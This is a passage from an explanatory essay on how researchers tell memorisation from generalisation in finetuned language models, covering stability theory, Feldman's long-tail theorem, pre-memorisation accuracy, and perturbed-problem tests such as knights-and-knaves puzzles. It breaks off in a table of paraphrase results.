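Finetuning a large model for several epochs breaks most of the conditions in that theorem. The learning rate usually rises to a peak first, and then seldom falls as fast as $c/t$. A constant learning rate $\eta$ stays below $c/t$ for $T$ steps only if $c$ is at least $\eta T$, so $q$ grows with the length of the run. The training loss on a target trace has no upper limit, and most finetuning uses adaptive optimisers instead of plain gradient descent. Both $G$ and $s$ are worst cases over all the weights a run might reach, and with eight billion weights they could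 be very large. The argument about the early part of the run also no longer applies after one epoch, because by then training has used every example.

The proof can still apply when finetuning starts from a pretrained model, since both imaginary runs can start from the same pretrained weights. But if the pretraining data contained the finetuning problems, those problems are not independent of those weights. Accuracy on them could then exceed accuracy on new problems even if finetuning changed nothing.

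Even with a tighter analysis of the optimiser, uniform stability gives no useful guarantee for finetuning that would fit a wrong answer as readily as the right one, whatever its test accuracy. Suppose we train one model on Natalia's problem with the answer 72 and another on the same data with that answer misprinted as 74. If the procedure fits whatever answers it gets, the first model answers 72 and the second answers 74. Replacing one example therefore raises the loss on the original example from 0 to 1, so $\gamma = 1$. Feldman makes the general point that a procedure which always fits its training data cannot have non-trivial uniform stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff had already concluded that a stable procedure must accept a significant number of training errors.

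### The long-tail theorem

Feldman proved that when many kinds of example are rare, a training procedure that accepts errors on the rare ones can fall well short of the best possible test accuracy.

In his basic model, the data consist of $N$ types of example, each with its own label. The learner doesn't know how common each type is, only a prior distribution over frequencies. Call a type a singleton if it appears exactly once among the $n$ training examples. A special case of the theorem is

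$$\text{expected test error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons not fitted}],$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a type. The chance of seeing a type exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a type, given that it appeared once. If the model gets a singleton wrong, it will also be wrong whenever that type comes up in testing, and on average this happens with frequency $\tau_1$.

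Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common type has frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one that the model doesn't fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to the expected error. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

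Many singletons aren't worth fitting, but the learner can't tell which. In Feldman's example, half of all draws come from $n/2$ types with frequency $1/n$ each, and the other half from $n^2/2$ types with frequency $1/n^2$ each. In a large dataset, about $0.18n$ types from the first group and about $0.5n$ from the second appear exactly once. Fitting the singletons from the second group gains almost nothing, because those types will hardly ever appear again. But the singleton types from the first group account for about 18% of new examples, and a learner that doesn't fit singletons gets those right only by guessing.

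Fitting a singleton counts as memorisation only if the learner couldn't have predicted its label from the other examples. That assumption is more plausible for arbitrary facts than for arithmetic, where a model might work out the answer to a rare problem. Feldman's extension to types with many members also assumes that all members share a label, and that a model's prediction on a training example resembles its predictions on the rest of the type. Compound interest problems have different answers, so their shared label would have to be something like the method. If the model stores one answer without learning the method, fitting that example won't help with the next compound interest problem.

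### How both results can be true

Stability theory limits the difference between training and test accuracy, while the long-tail theorem concerns test accuracy itself. For example, a cautious training procedure might reach 80% on training problems and 79% on new ones, while an aggressive procedure reaches 100% and 86%. The cautious procedure has a gap of 1 point, compared with 14 for the aggressive one, but the aggressive procedure produces the better model. Stability guarantees a small gap, but a small gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for high test accuracy.

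Together, the two results imply a trade-off. If removing a training example can change the model's chance of a correct answer by at most 10 percentage points, then a rare problem that the model could never solve without training on it will be solved at most 10% of the time after training. Limiting the influence of every example therefore prevents the model from fitting the rare examples that, according to the long-tail theorem, it should fit.

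Results from differential privacy, a family of training methods that strictly limit the influence of any one example, give some evidence that limiting this influence lowers accuracy. In results that Feldman cites, private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, against 99.2% without privacy. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it reached 82.7%, against 92.8% without privacy. The gap between training and test error was very small under private training. Feldman attributes the lower accuracy to rare examples that the model did not memorise, which fits the pattern of errors on atypical images. However, private training also adds random noise, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

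The aggressive procedure can still be fairly stable on average. With a gap of 14 points, its average memorisation score is about 0.14, even if its uniform stability is as bad as possible.

Memorised examples may also help with problems unlike any single training example. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied a linear model in which each example contains a few features, some common and some very rare. They showed that a model which fits its training data as closely as possible, with the smallest weights that do so, can learn features that appeared only once. It can then handle test examples that combine $t$ such features, even in combinations that never occurred in training. The expected squared error on these examples is at most about $t\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the training labels. The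 bound grows with $t$ because the model learns each rare feature from a single noisy label, and the noise from each label adds to the error.

Linear models combine features simply by adding them. Zhou and colleagues also trained neural networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest digit in the training data. A network that processed each digit separately did well on unfamiliar combinations containing a 9, but one that processed all three together did significantly worse. They then added characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, with each character appearing exactly once in training. Networks that could combine digits correctly added two of these characters, provided they had memorised the training data. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, prevented this memorisation and significantly lowered accuracy. By analogy, memorising one compound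 interest problem might help a language model solve a problem that mixes interest and taxes, but only if the model can use the memorised part separately. The experiments don't show whether language models can do this, because they used small image networks.

### Stability of the trace and stability of the answer

Like the memorisation score, stability depends on whether the loss is based on the wording or the final answer. A trace-level loss measures how improbable the target trace is under the model. An answer-level loss is the chance that a sampled solution ends in the wrong number. A procedure can be stable under the answer-level loss even if it is unstable under the trace-level loss.

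The chance of a correct answer is a sum over every solution that ends in the right number:

$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid x] = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{answer}(y)=a} p(y \mid x).$$

The target trace is only one term in this sum. Training on it can move probability from other valid solutions to the trace and leave the total almost unchanged. Suppose Natalia's target trace has 50 tokens, and that training on it lowers its perplexity from 2 to 1.01. Sampling at temperature 1 might then give these invented results:

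| Sampled solution | Trained without the problem | Trained with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The target trace, word for word | almost 0% | 61% |
| Another solution ending in 72 | 95% | 36% |
| A solution ending in another number | 5% | 3% |

The chance of producing the exact trace has risen from almost zero to 61%, while accuracy has risen from 95% to 97%. The answer-level memorisation score is 0.02.

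If every training problem behaved like this, the model would copy the whole training set and still generalise. The swapping argument applies to each loss separately. Target traces would be far more probable for training problems than for new ones, so the trace-level gap would be large, but the accuracy gap would be about two points. Ruan and colleagues' overtrained model assigned very low probability to the reference solutions to test problems but still solved most of those problems. This result is at least consistent with a large trace-level gap and a small accuracy gap.

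The reverse can also happen, for example when a model retains little except the number 72, so neither kind of stability implies the other. Stability of the whole distribution over solutions would imply both, because if little total probability moves between solutions, neither the trace nor the set of correct solutions can gain much probability.

How the model generates its answer also matters for the answer-level loss. At temperature 0, the model gives the same answer to a problem every time, and that answer is either right or wrong. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that with a right-or-wrong loss, the uniform stability of a deterministic procedure can only be 0 or 1, because one answer changing between right and wrong is enough to make it 1. They replaced this loss with one that varies smoothly with the classifier's confidence. Measuring accuracy over many sampled solutions serves a similar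 purpose for a language model.

### Single examples and altered prompts

A small average generalisation gap, like a small average memorisation score, doesn't show whether the model has memorised a particular problem. The 95% in a high-probability bound means that the bound holds for at least 95% of random draws of the whole dataset, not that 95% of the problems have escaped memorisation.

Uniform stability is the exception because it covers every example. If a procedure had answer-level uniform stability of 0.05, no training problem could have a memorisation score above 0.05, and a developer would know without retraining that leaving out any one problem would barely change the model's chance of solving it. But a procedure loses this guarantee once it can fit arbitrary answers. The long-tail theorem doesn't show whether a particular problem was memorised either, because it averages over frequencies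 that the learner doesn't know. A developer would still have to estimate that problem's score by retraining on random subsets or by a method that needs less compute.

The swapping proof doesn't cover altered prompts either, for a different reason. It compares training problems with new problems from the same source, and Natalia's problem followed by an unfamiliar opening such as "We know that" doesn't come from that source. Uniform stability does apply to such a prompt, because its definition includes every possible input. So removing a training example can't change the loss on the altered prompt by more than $\beta$, but the loss itself can still be large. For example, a procedure that ignores its training data is perfectly stable and may get every altered prompt wrong.

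## The case for reading one run: accuracy before copying

Retraining and stability theory both compare models at the end of training, while Kang and colleagues examine a single run as it progresses. One model might work out that Natalia sold 72 clips before it learns the wording of the target trace, while another might get the problem wrong until it can copy the trace. Both end up answering correctly in the same words, but their earlier checkpoints differ. Kang and colleagues argue that accuracy before copying shows what a model can do without copying, and that its average over the training set predicts accuracy on new problems.

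### Two routes to the same answer

In one experiment, three models were finetuned on GSM8K for six epochs, each with a different peak learning rate. In all three, accuracy on the training problems rose and the perplexity of the target traces fell. On some problems a model went straight from wrong answers to copying the target trace, while on others it first produced correct solutions in different words. How often a model produced its own correct solution before copying depended on the learning rate.

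Each update on Natalia's problem makes the model more likely to produce one particular trace. If the model answers 72 in different words while it still assigns that trace a fairly low probability, it isn't reproducing the trace. Its ability presumably comes from the thousands of other training problems or from pretraining (which may have included this problem). Those sources would also help it with a new problem of the same kind. But if the model gets the answer right only once it can copy the trace, those sources weren't enough, and it would probably fail on a similar new problem.

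This reasoning has a gap. By the end of the first epoch, the model has trained on every problem once, and it could have learned a final answer while the perplexity of the trace was still above the threshold. Accuracy measured before copying could therefore still reflect something the model learned from those problems. Whether this makes much difference is an empirical question.

### The definition

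For one training problem, let $\mathrm{Acc}_m$ be the model's accuracy after epoch $m$, $\mathrm{Perp}_m$ the perplexity of the target trace, and $p$ the copying threshold. Masked accuracy counts correct answers only while the model isn't copying:

$$\mathrm{MaskedAcc}_m = \mathrm{Acc}_m \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{Perp}_m > p\}.$$

The last factor is 1 if the perplexity is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Pre-memorisation accuracy after epoch $m$ is then

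$$\mathrm{PreMemAcc}_m = \min\left\{\max_{1 \le m' \le m} \mathrm{MaskedAcc}_{m'},\; \mathrm{Acc}_m\right\}.$$

(One sentence in the 2024 preprint has the inequality backwards and calls an example memorised when its perplexity is above $p$. The formula is right, since low perplexity is what indicates copying.)

Here are two invented problems over four epochs, with a threshold of 1.2:

| Epoch | Natalia: accuracy | Perplexity | Masked accuracy | Compound interest: accuracy | Perplexity | Masked accuracy |
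|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.01 | 0 |

After four epochs, the model answers both problems correctly every time and copies both traces. The best masked accuracy is 0.7 for Natalia's problem and 0.1 for the compound interest problem. Both are below the current accuracy of 1.0, so they are also the pre-memorisation accuracies. If the training data were split equally between problems like these two, training accuracy would be 100%, but the average pre-memorisation accuracy would predict a test accuracy of about 40%.

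The formula takes a maximum because masked accuracy drops to 0 once copying begins. Without it, every copied problem would score 0, whatever the model could do earlier. The formula also takes a minimum to account for forgetting. If accuracy on Natalia's problem later fell to 0.5, a pre-memorisation accuracy of 0.7 would credit the model with an ability it no longer shows, so the formula lowers the value to 0.5. Kang and colleagues say such falls are uncommon.

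If the model isn't currently copying a problem, its pre-memorisation accuracy on that problem equals its present accuracy. The maximum in the formula then includes the present epoch, so it can't be lower than the present accuracy, and the minimum of the two is the present accuracy. The measure therefore differs from ordinary training accuracy only on problems that the model currently copies.

For those problems, the score depends partly on when the researcher saved checkpoints. Accuracy on Natalia's problem rose from 0.7 to 0.9 while the model was starting to copy, and an extra checkpoint halfway through the third epoch might have given 0.8. If a model copies a trace at every checkpoint, the score is 0 even if the model could have solved the problem before finetuning.

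### Predicting test accuracy across 52 runs

Kang and colleagues tested the measure on two open models, Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B, each finetuned on GSM8K and on MATH. Peak learning rates ranged from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$, with the highest used only for Gemma. Most runs lasted one, three or six epochs on the full training set. Others used half the data for six epochs or a quarter for twelve, so they took as many training steps as three epochs on the full set.

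They compared average pre-memorisation accuracy with test accuracy at checkpoints from all these runs and summarised the agreement with the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \hat{a}_j)^2}{\sum_j (a_j - \bar{a})^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the test accuracy of checkpoint $j$, $\hat{a}_j$ is the predicted value and $\bar{a}$ is the mean test accuracy. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. The size of a typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the test accuracies. The last column shows what this would be if that standard deviation were 10 percentage points, a figure chosen only for illustration.

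| Model and dataset | Runs | $R^2$ | Illustrative error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B, GSM8K | 13 | 0.94 | 2.4 |
| Llama3 8B, MATH | 11 | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| Gemma2 9B, GSM8K | 14 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Gemma2 9B, MATH | 14 | 0.88 | 3.5 |

The points also lie close to the line where the two accuracies are equal, so the measure approximates test accuracy as well as correlating with it.

Some of this agreement between pre-memorisation accuracy and test accuracy is to be expected. A model trained briefly, or at a very low learning rate, copies few traces, so its pre-memorisation accuracy is nearly the same as its training accuracy. Its test accuracy should also be close to its training accuracy, because it has had little chance to memorise. Including such runs also widens the range of test accuracies, which raises $R^2$ for errors of a given size. The harder cases are runs that reach near-perfect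 training accuracy but differ on the test set. Pre-memorisation accuracy can tell these runs apart too, which training accuracy can't do.

The figures above come from a November 2024 preprint of a study that Kang and colleagues also presented at a NeurIPS workshop that year. The final version, *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2025), appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference. Its new title limits the claim to mathematics, but its abstract uses stronger wording than the preprint's. The preprint's abstract says that the measure can "reliably predict" test accuracy with an $R^2$ of "around or exceeding 0.9", while the final abstract says "almost perfectly predict" and puts $R^2$ at 0.9 or more. The preprint's $R^2$ of 0.88 for Gemma2 on MATH meets the final wording only if rounded.

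### Choosing the threshold

To choose $p$, Kang and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that made pre-memorisation accuracy the best predictor of test accuracy. They chose one value for each combination of model and dataset and used it for all of that combination's runs. They therefore needed some test accuracies to choose $p$ before they could use the measure to predict any.

The choice of threshold gives the measure a good deal of freedom. At a threshold of 1, almost nothing counts as copying, and the measure equals training accuracy. Raising the threshold can only lower the average, because more checkpoints count as copying, and a high enough threshold brings it to 0. So if a single checkpoint's test accuracy is below its training accuracy, some threshold will closely match that test accuracy whether or not the theory is right. The fact that one threshold works for runs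 with very different learning rates, lengths and amounts of data still needs explaining.

Two checks on GSM8K with Llama3 8B address the worry that the threshold $p$ was fitted to the results. In the first, the researchers chose $p$ using only one to three runs and predicted test accuracy for the rest. $R^2$ stayed high as long as the calibration runs covered a range of test accuracies and included some memorisation. In the second, they chose $p$ on half of the test problems and evaluated the predictions on the other half, again with good results. The first check is much more informative, because a model's accuracy is usually about the same on two halves of a test set, so a threshold that fits one half will almost certainly fit the other.

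Calibration also requires a held-out set, and a developer who has one can measure the test accuracy of any later run directly. As with retraining, the measure would then be worth using only for its values on individual problems.

Those individual values can be wrong even when their average is good, because the threshold is the same for every problem and errors can cancel. Suppose a model can solve a formulaic problem 90% of the time from the start, but the solution is so predictable that the target trace has a perplexity of 1.15 at every checkpoint. With a threshold of 1.2, the score is 0 instead of 0.9. On another problem, the model has memorised only the final answer and gets it right 90% of the time while the trace's perplexity is still 1.4. The score is 0.9, although the model can't solve the problem. The average over the two problems is exactly right. Calibrating $p$ against test accuracy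 makes such cancellation more likely, since it favours any threshold at which the overestimates and underestimates balance.

### Earlier predictors

Kang and colleagues also compared their measure with three earlier ways of predicting the generalisation gap, using the Llama3 8B runs on GSM8K.

| Predictor | What it measures | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-memorisation accuracy | Accuracy before copying | 0.98 |
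| Gradient variance | How much the gradient differs between five small batches of training data | −0.72 |
| Distance from initialisation | The sum of squared changes in the weights during finetuning | 0.59 |
| Average thresholded confidence | The share of training problems on which the model's confidence exceeds a calibrated level | −0.04 |

A plausible explanation for the negative sign for gradient variance is that the models with the largest gaps are often those that fit all their training data almost perfectly. Their gradients are small everywhere, so they can't vary much. Distance from initialisation mixes useful changes to the weights with useless ones.

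The comparison somewhat favoured pre-memorisation accuracy. Average thresholded confidence was designed for unlabelled held-out data, but the researchers applied it to training data, where memorisation raises confidence regardless of skill. They also set its confidence level using one model, trained for three epochs, whereas the main results for pre-memorisation accuracy use the threshold that worked best across all the runs. Given the calibration check on one to three runs, this choice of threshold probably explains little of the difference.

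A comparison with a simpler measure from the same record, such as training accuracy after the first epoch, would have been more revealing. By then a model has seen each problem only once and has usually had little chance to copy. If first-epoch accuracy predicted test accuracy equally well, the perplexity threshold would be unnecessary. If it did worse, that would be good evidence that the point at which a model starts to copy matters.

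The 0.98 correlation also connects the measure to leave-one-out memorisation scores, which come from retraining without each example. For independent examples, the average of these scores is approximately the generalisation gap, so a measure that tracks the gap must also track the average score. In the invented example, if the finished model has an accuracy of 1.0 on Natalia's problem and a pre-memorisation accuracy of 0.7, the implied leave-one-out score is the difference, 0.3. The correlation supports such estimates only on average, so 0.3 could be wrong for this problem.

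### Unfamiliar openings on training problems

Kang and colleagues tested finished models on their own training problems to find out whether the values for individual problems are meaningful. They used one model finetuned on GSM8K and another on MATH, both for six epochs at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. They grouped the training problems by pre-memorisation accuracy, then sampled answers to each problem with the original prompt and with each of the two neutral openings, "First" and "We know that".

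With the original prompts, the models were almost perfect in every group. With either opening, accuracy fell significantly, and much further on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. It generally stayed high on problems with high pre-memorisation accuracy.

This is better evidence for the values of individual problems than the $R^2$ results, because it isn't averaged over the whole dataset or calibrated against the outcome. The finished model was equally accurate on both kinds of problem when given the original prompts, but information from the earlier checkpoints predicted how it would behave on altered prompts. If a model once had several ways of reaching 72, it apparently still had some of them after it began to copy.

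A model may still copy a memorised solution after an unfamiliar opening. It could continue "We know that" with "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" and then reproduce the rest of the solution it memorised. Such cases would make copied solutions look more robust than they are, so the true difference between the groups may be larger than the test shows.

But an opening could also disrupt ordinary problem-solving. Hard problems may be especially sensitive to this, and they are also likely to have low pre-memorisation accuracy. A useful control would be to add the same openings to unseen problems of similar difficulty. If accuracy on these fell just as sharply, the test would mostly be measuring difficulty. If accuracy fell only on training problems, that would suggest that the model depends on the stored trace.

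The openings also leave the question unchanged, so a model that has memorised only the number 72 can write almost anything after "First", finish with 72 and pass.

### Collecting more data where accuracy was low

If low pre-memorisation accuracy identifies problems that a model has copied without learning to solve, then more examples of that kind should help more than extra examples chosen at random. Kang and colleagues tried this with a procedure that they repeated for five rounds:

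1. Train a model on the original data plus any problems added so far.
2. Calculate pre-memorisation accuracy for each original problem.
3. Select the problems that score below 0.75, have a GPT model write rephrased versions, and add these to the training data.

They finetuned Llama3 8B on GSM8K, and finetuned DeepSeekMath 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the three easiest levels of MATH. For both models, they compared the procedure with three other ways of choosing which problems to rephrase. The first was random selection. The second roughly estimated difficulty from the number of lines in the GSM8K solution or the difficulty level given in MATH. The third, Instruction-Following Difficulty, divides the perplexity of a solution trace given its problem by the perplexity of the trace alone. A high ratio means that the problem does little to help the model predict the trace.

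Selecting by pre-memorisation accuracy worked best, and its advantage over the other methods grew with the size of the dataset. On GSM8K, random selection needed about twice as much data to reach the same test accuracy, and on MATH it needed 1.5 times as much. The preprint gives these factors only for the comparison with random selection, though the abstract of the ICML version could be read as applying them to the other methods as well.

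The result makes the measure useful in practice, but it's less direct evidence about memorisation, because training on more examples of whatever a model finds hard could help even if the model had memorised nothing. The other two difficulty measures did worse, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation, since picking problems with long solutions isn't enough. But the researchers measured pre-memorisation accuracy on the model being trained and updated it every round. The solution lengths and difficulty levels were fixed in advance, and the Instruction-Following Difficulty scores came from a model trained for two epochs on the test set. The researchers used that model only for scoring, so the test results remain valid. Some of the advantage could therefore come from adapting the selection to the current model. Selecting by accuracy after the first epoch in each round would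 have helped to separate the two explanations.

### The same order of events with wrong answers

The preceding experiments do not show whether a model's early correct answers come from partial memory of the training data. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Reason to Rote* by giving models wrong answers to memorise.

They trained a small four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. For 5% of the sums, they replaced the correct total with a random one that differed in every digit. For example, 3012 + 2473 might be given as 7143 instead of 5485. The model can fit such an example only by memorising it. Because the correct total for that sum appears nowhere in the training data, a model that gives it must be adding.

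By step 4,000, the model was giving the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums. After about step 5,000, it began switching to the wrong totals in the data, and eventually learned almost all of them. Before the switch, its accuracy on the corrupted sums closely matched its accuracy on unseen sums. Du and colleagues connect this result with Kang and colleagues' finding. The corrupted sums are in one respect a cleaner demonstration, because partial memory of the training answer would have pulled the model towards the wrong total, 7143, and away from the correct one, 5485.

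After memorising the wrong totals, the model could still add unseen sums with near-perfect accuracy. When the researchers decoded its internal state on the corrupted sums after the second layer, they found the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. After the next layer, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%. The model was apparently still working out the correct answer before replacing it with the stored one. This supports using an earlier checkpoint as evidence about a finished model.

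A second task consisted of questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training data. To answer correctly, a model has to identify the mentor first. When the researchers removed information about this intermediate person from the model's internal states, the model also became worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorised. Recall seems to rely partly on the same steps as reasoning, so a copied answer doesn't show that the model has stopped reasoning.

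The experiment supports the claim that early accuracy reflects general skill, but the models were very small and the tasks were artificial. The addition model also learned to solve almost every sum, so the experiment doesn't test whether early accuracy can distinguish the training problems a model can solve from those it can't.

Searches found no independent study that repeats Kang and colleagues' measurements on newer language models. Ruan and colleagues describe Kang and colleagues' work as the most similar to their own, but they studied the effects of excessive memorisation and did not replicate the measure. The direct evidence still comes from two mathematics datasets and two models released in 2024, plus one more model in the data-collection experiment.

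### Where the measure applies

Measuring pre-memorisation accuracy requires telling a correct answer from a copied one. This is possible only when the problem has a target trace and several valid ways to write a solution.

If the answer is a single token, the measure can't separate accuracy from copying. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of $q$. Its accuracy when sampled at temperature 1 is $q$, and the perplexity of the label is $1/q$. With a threshold of 1.2, the model counts as copying once $q$ reaches about 0.83. If $q$ goes from 0.1 to 0.6 to 0.99 over three epochs, pre-memorisation accuracy is 0.6, whether the model learned a general rule or memorised the label. The measure records only the last checkpoint value of $q$ below the cut-off. Du and colleagues could use single-token answers only because the answers they wanted the model to memorise were wrong.

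For ordinary classification, researchers have used other signals. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) uses the model's state after 0.2 to 0.4 epochs to predict which examples it will memorise, and checks the predictions against separately trained comparison models.

It may also be unclear what generalising from short factual answers would mean. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), two Qwen2.5 models learned a collection of facts, with memorisation above 95% by epochs 12 to 16. Accuracy on questions that required chaining facts together was never above 10% after epoch 5 and ended at 5%. On questions about the intersection of several facts, accuracy rose along with memorisation and ended at 93% to 96%. No single score for the training examples could have predicted both results.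 Kang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by testing on problems from the same source as the training data.

The measure also assumes that a model does most of its learning about a problem before it starts to copy. Du and colleagues mention an exception in a footnote, "grokking", in which a model memorises its training data first and generalises only much later. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports a milder version in large language models, where performance on benchmark tasks jumped some time after the loss on related pretraining data had settled. If this happened during finetuning, pre-memorisation accuracy would be too low, since it can't rise for a problem while the model is copying it. Some evidence suggests that finetuning on long worked solutions behaves differently. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating the same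 data kept improving test performance until the model could predict nearly every token of the training solutions, and that the gains then levelled off. Even so, some gains could come after a trace has crossed the copying threshold.

The measure also depends on the source of the target traces. GSM8K's human-written solutions usually have somewhat high perplexity for a model at first. Many developers instead finetune a model on correct solutions that it generated itself. Those traces can have low perplexity before training starts, because they are what the model would write anyway. With a threshold calibrated on human-written solutions, the measure could count these problems as copied from the first checkpoint onward and give them a score of 0, even though the model has already solved them.

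In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, there may be no target trace. The model can still memorise final answers, but there is no fixed text whose perplexity would fall as it does so. The model's own solutions wouldn't work as a reference, because a model tends to give high probability to what it writes, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

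## The case for testing altered problems

Changing the problem can expose a model that has memorised only the number 72, which an unfamiliar opening can't do. If Natalia sells clips to 60 friends in April and half as many in May, the total is 90, so a model that has stored only 72 will fail, while one that halves and adds will still get the right answer.

On this view, robustness is about how a model behaves, and the way to measure it is to change the problem and see how the model responds. Training history matters to a developer mainly because it helps predict how the finished model will handle other problems, and those predictions can be wrong. Kang and colleagues themselves used altered prompts to check whether pre-memorisation accuracy is informative about individual problems.

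Researchers can also use altered problems to answer questions that the other methods leave open. If the training data contain only one compound interest problem, changing its interest rate would show whether the model learned a method from it. Changing the numbers can also reveal that a model memorised an answer during pretraining, which retraining and the finetuning record would not show. The test needs no checkpoints or target traces, so outsiders can run it when a developer publishes neither.

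### Knights and knaves

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built such a test from logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which.

In one puzzle, Oliver says "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", and Jacob says "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight". If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two differ and Oliver is again a knight. Oliver is therefore telling the truth, which makes Jacob a knave.

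In general, let $B_i$ be true if person $i$ is a knight, and let $S_i$ be that person's statement. A solution is any assignment of roles in which each person is a knight exactly when that person's statement is true:

$$B_i = S_i \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } N.$$

A program can check all $2^N$ assignments, so it can generate new puzzles, change them and recompute the answers without human help. Xie and colleagues made two kinds of change to the logic. One replaces a single claim inside a statement, and the other replaces a person's whole statement. In this example, Jacob's statement stays the same throughout:

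| Version | Oliver's statement | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave | Oliver is a knight, Jacob a knave |
| One claim changed | Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight | Both are knights |
| Whole statement changed | If Oliver is a knight, then Jacob is a knight | Both are knights |

The same two steps solve all three versions. The program looks for changed puzzles with exactly one solution, different from the original puzzle's, so a model that repeats a memorised answer will fail.

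Xie and colleagues also changed the wording of the puzzles in four ways. They used uncommon names, renamed the roles (to saint and sinner, for instance), reordered the statements, or swapped the roles so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie. Uncommon names and reordered statements don't change the logical solution, so a model that still recognises the puzzle could answer from memory.

### A score from accuracy and consistency

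The memorisation score combines two quantities. Accuracy is the share of puzzles that the model solves as given. The consistency ratio is the share of those solved puzzles that it also solves after a change. Then

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency ratio}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}.$$

Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles and still solves 450 of them after they are altered. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 0.5 and its score is 0.45. A model that solves only 50 of the 1,000 puzzles, and still solves 5 of them after the change, scores 0.045 even though it can solve very few of the puzzles. A low score is therefore a good sign only if accuracy is high.

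If the model solves a puzzle, the puzzle's score is 0 if the model also solves the changed version and 1 if it doesn't. This score depends on a single answer, so chance affects it, especially in a two-person puzzle with only four possible answers. Testing several changed versions of each puzzle would give a proportion instead.

Unlike the leave-one-out memorisation score, this one compares two problems on a single model, so nobody has to retrain anything.

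### Memorisation and generalisation rose together

Xie and colleagues finetuned Llama3 8B for up to 50 epochs and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for 5. They trained separate models for each puzzle size, from two to eight people, mostly on 1,000 puzzles each. They trained some models on answers alone and others on answers with worked reasoning.

GPT-4o mini reached nearly perfect accuracy on its training puzzles. But memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles, so a model could solve about half of these puzzles only in their original form. Changes to the logic generally produced higher memorisation scores than changes to the wording.

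Over the same epochs, accuracy on unseen puzzles rose as well. The models also became more consistent on the training puzzles they solved, even as their memorisation scores went up. Some invented numbers show how both can happen:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles solved, out of 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Also solved after a change | 90 | 500 |
| Consistency ratio | 0.3 | 0.5 |
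| Memorisation score | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The late model has memorised more puzzles than the early one, but it can also solve far more of the changed versions. A high memorisation score therefore doesn't mean that training has gone badly.

Other results support the idea that the models learned something general. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of unseen ones. It had scored close to zero before finetuning, and random guessing among the 256 possible answers would solve about 0.4%.

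Llama3 8B improved on unseen puzzles even when every training answer had at least one role wrong. GPT-4o mini did not, but it did improve when at most half of the answers were wrong. Many of the wrong answers were partly right, and Llama3 8B may have learned from the correct parts. Xie and colleagues leave open whether their models learned the full logic or shortcuts that work on only some puzzles.

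The experiment suggests that a model with 100% training accuracy may have both memorised its training problems and learned to solve them. The same method also works for models trained on bare answers, where pre-memorisation accuracy can't be used because there is no worked solution for the model to copy.

These experiments date from 2024 and used models that were modest even then. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of eight-person puzzles without finetuning, compared with at most 11% for the other models tested. Searches found no study that repeats the finetuning experiment on newer models. Later researchers have instead altered other kinds of problem and tried to trace what the models recall.

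### Rewording the question

The questions in an existing benchmark are easy to reword. Navarro Carranza (2025) did this in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* with ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Two models with about seven billion parameters each answered about 300 questions from ARC's easy part and 299 from its harder part. They answered each question as written and again after the other model had reworded it, with the answer options unchanged.

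| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Easy | 90% | 84% |
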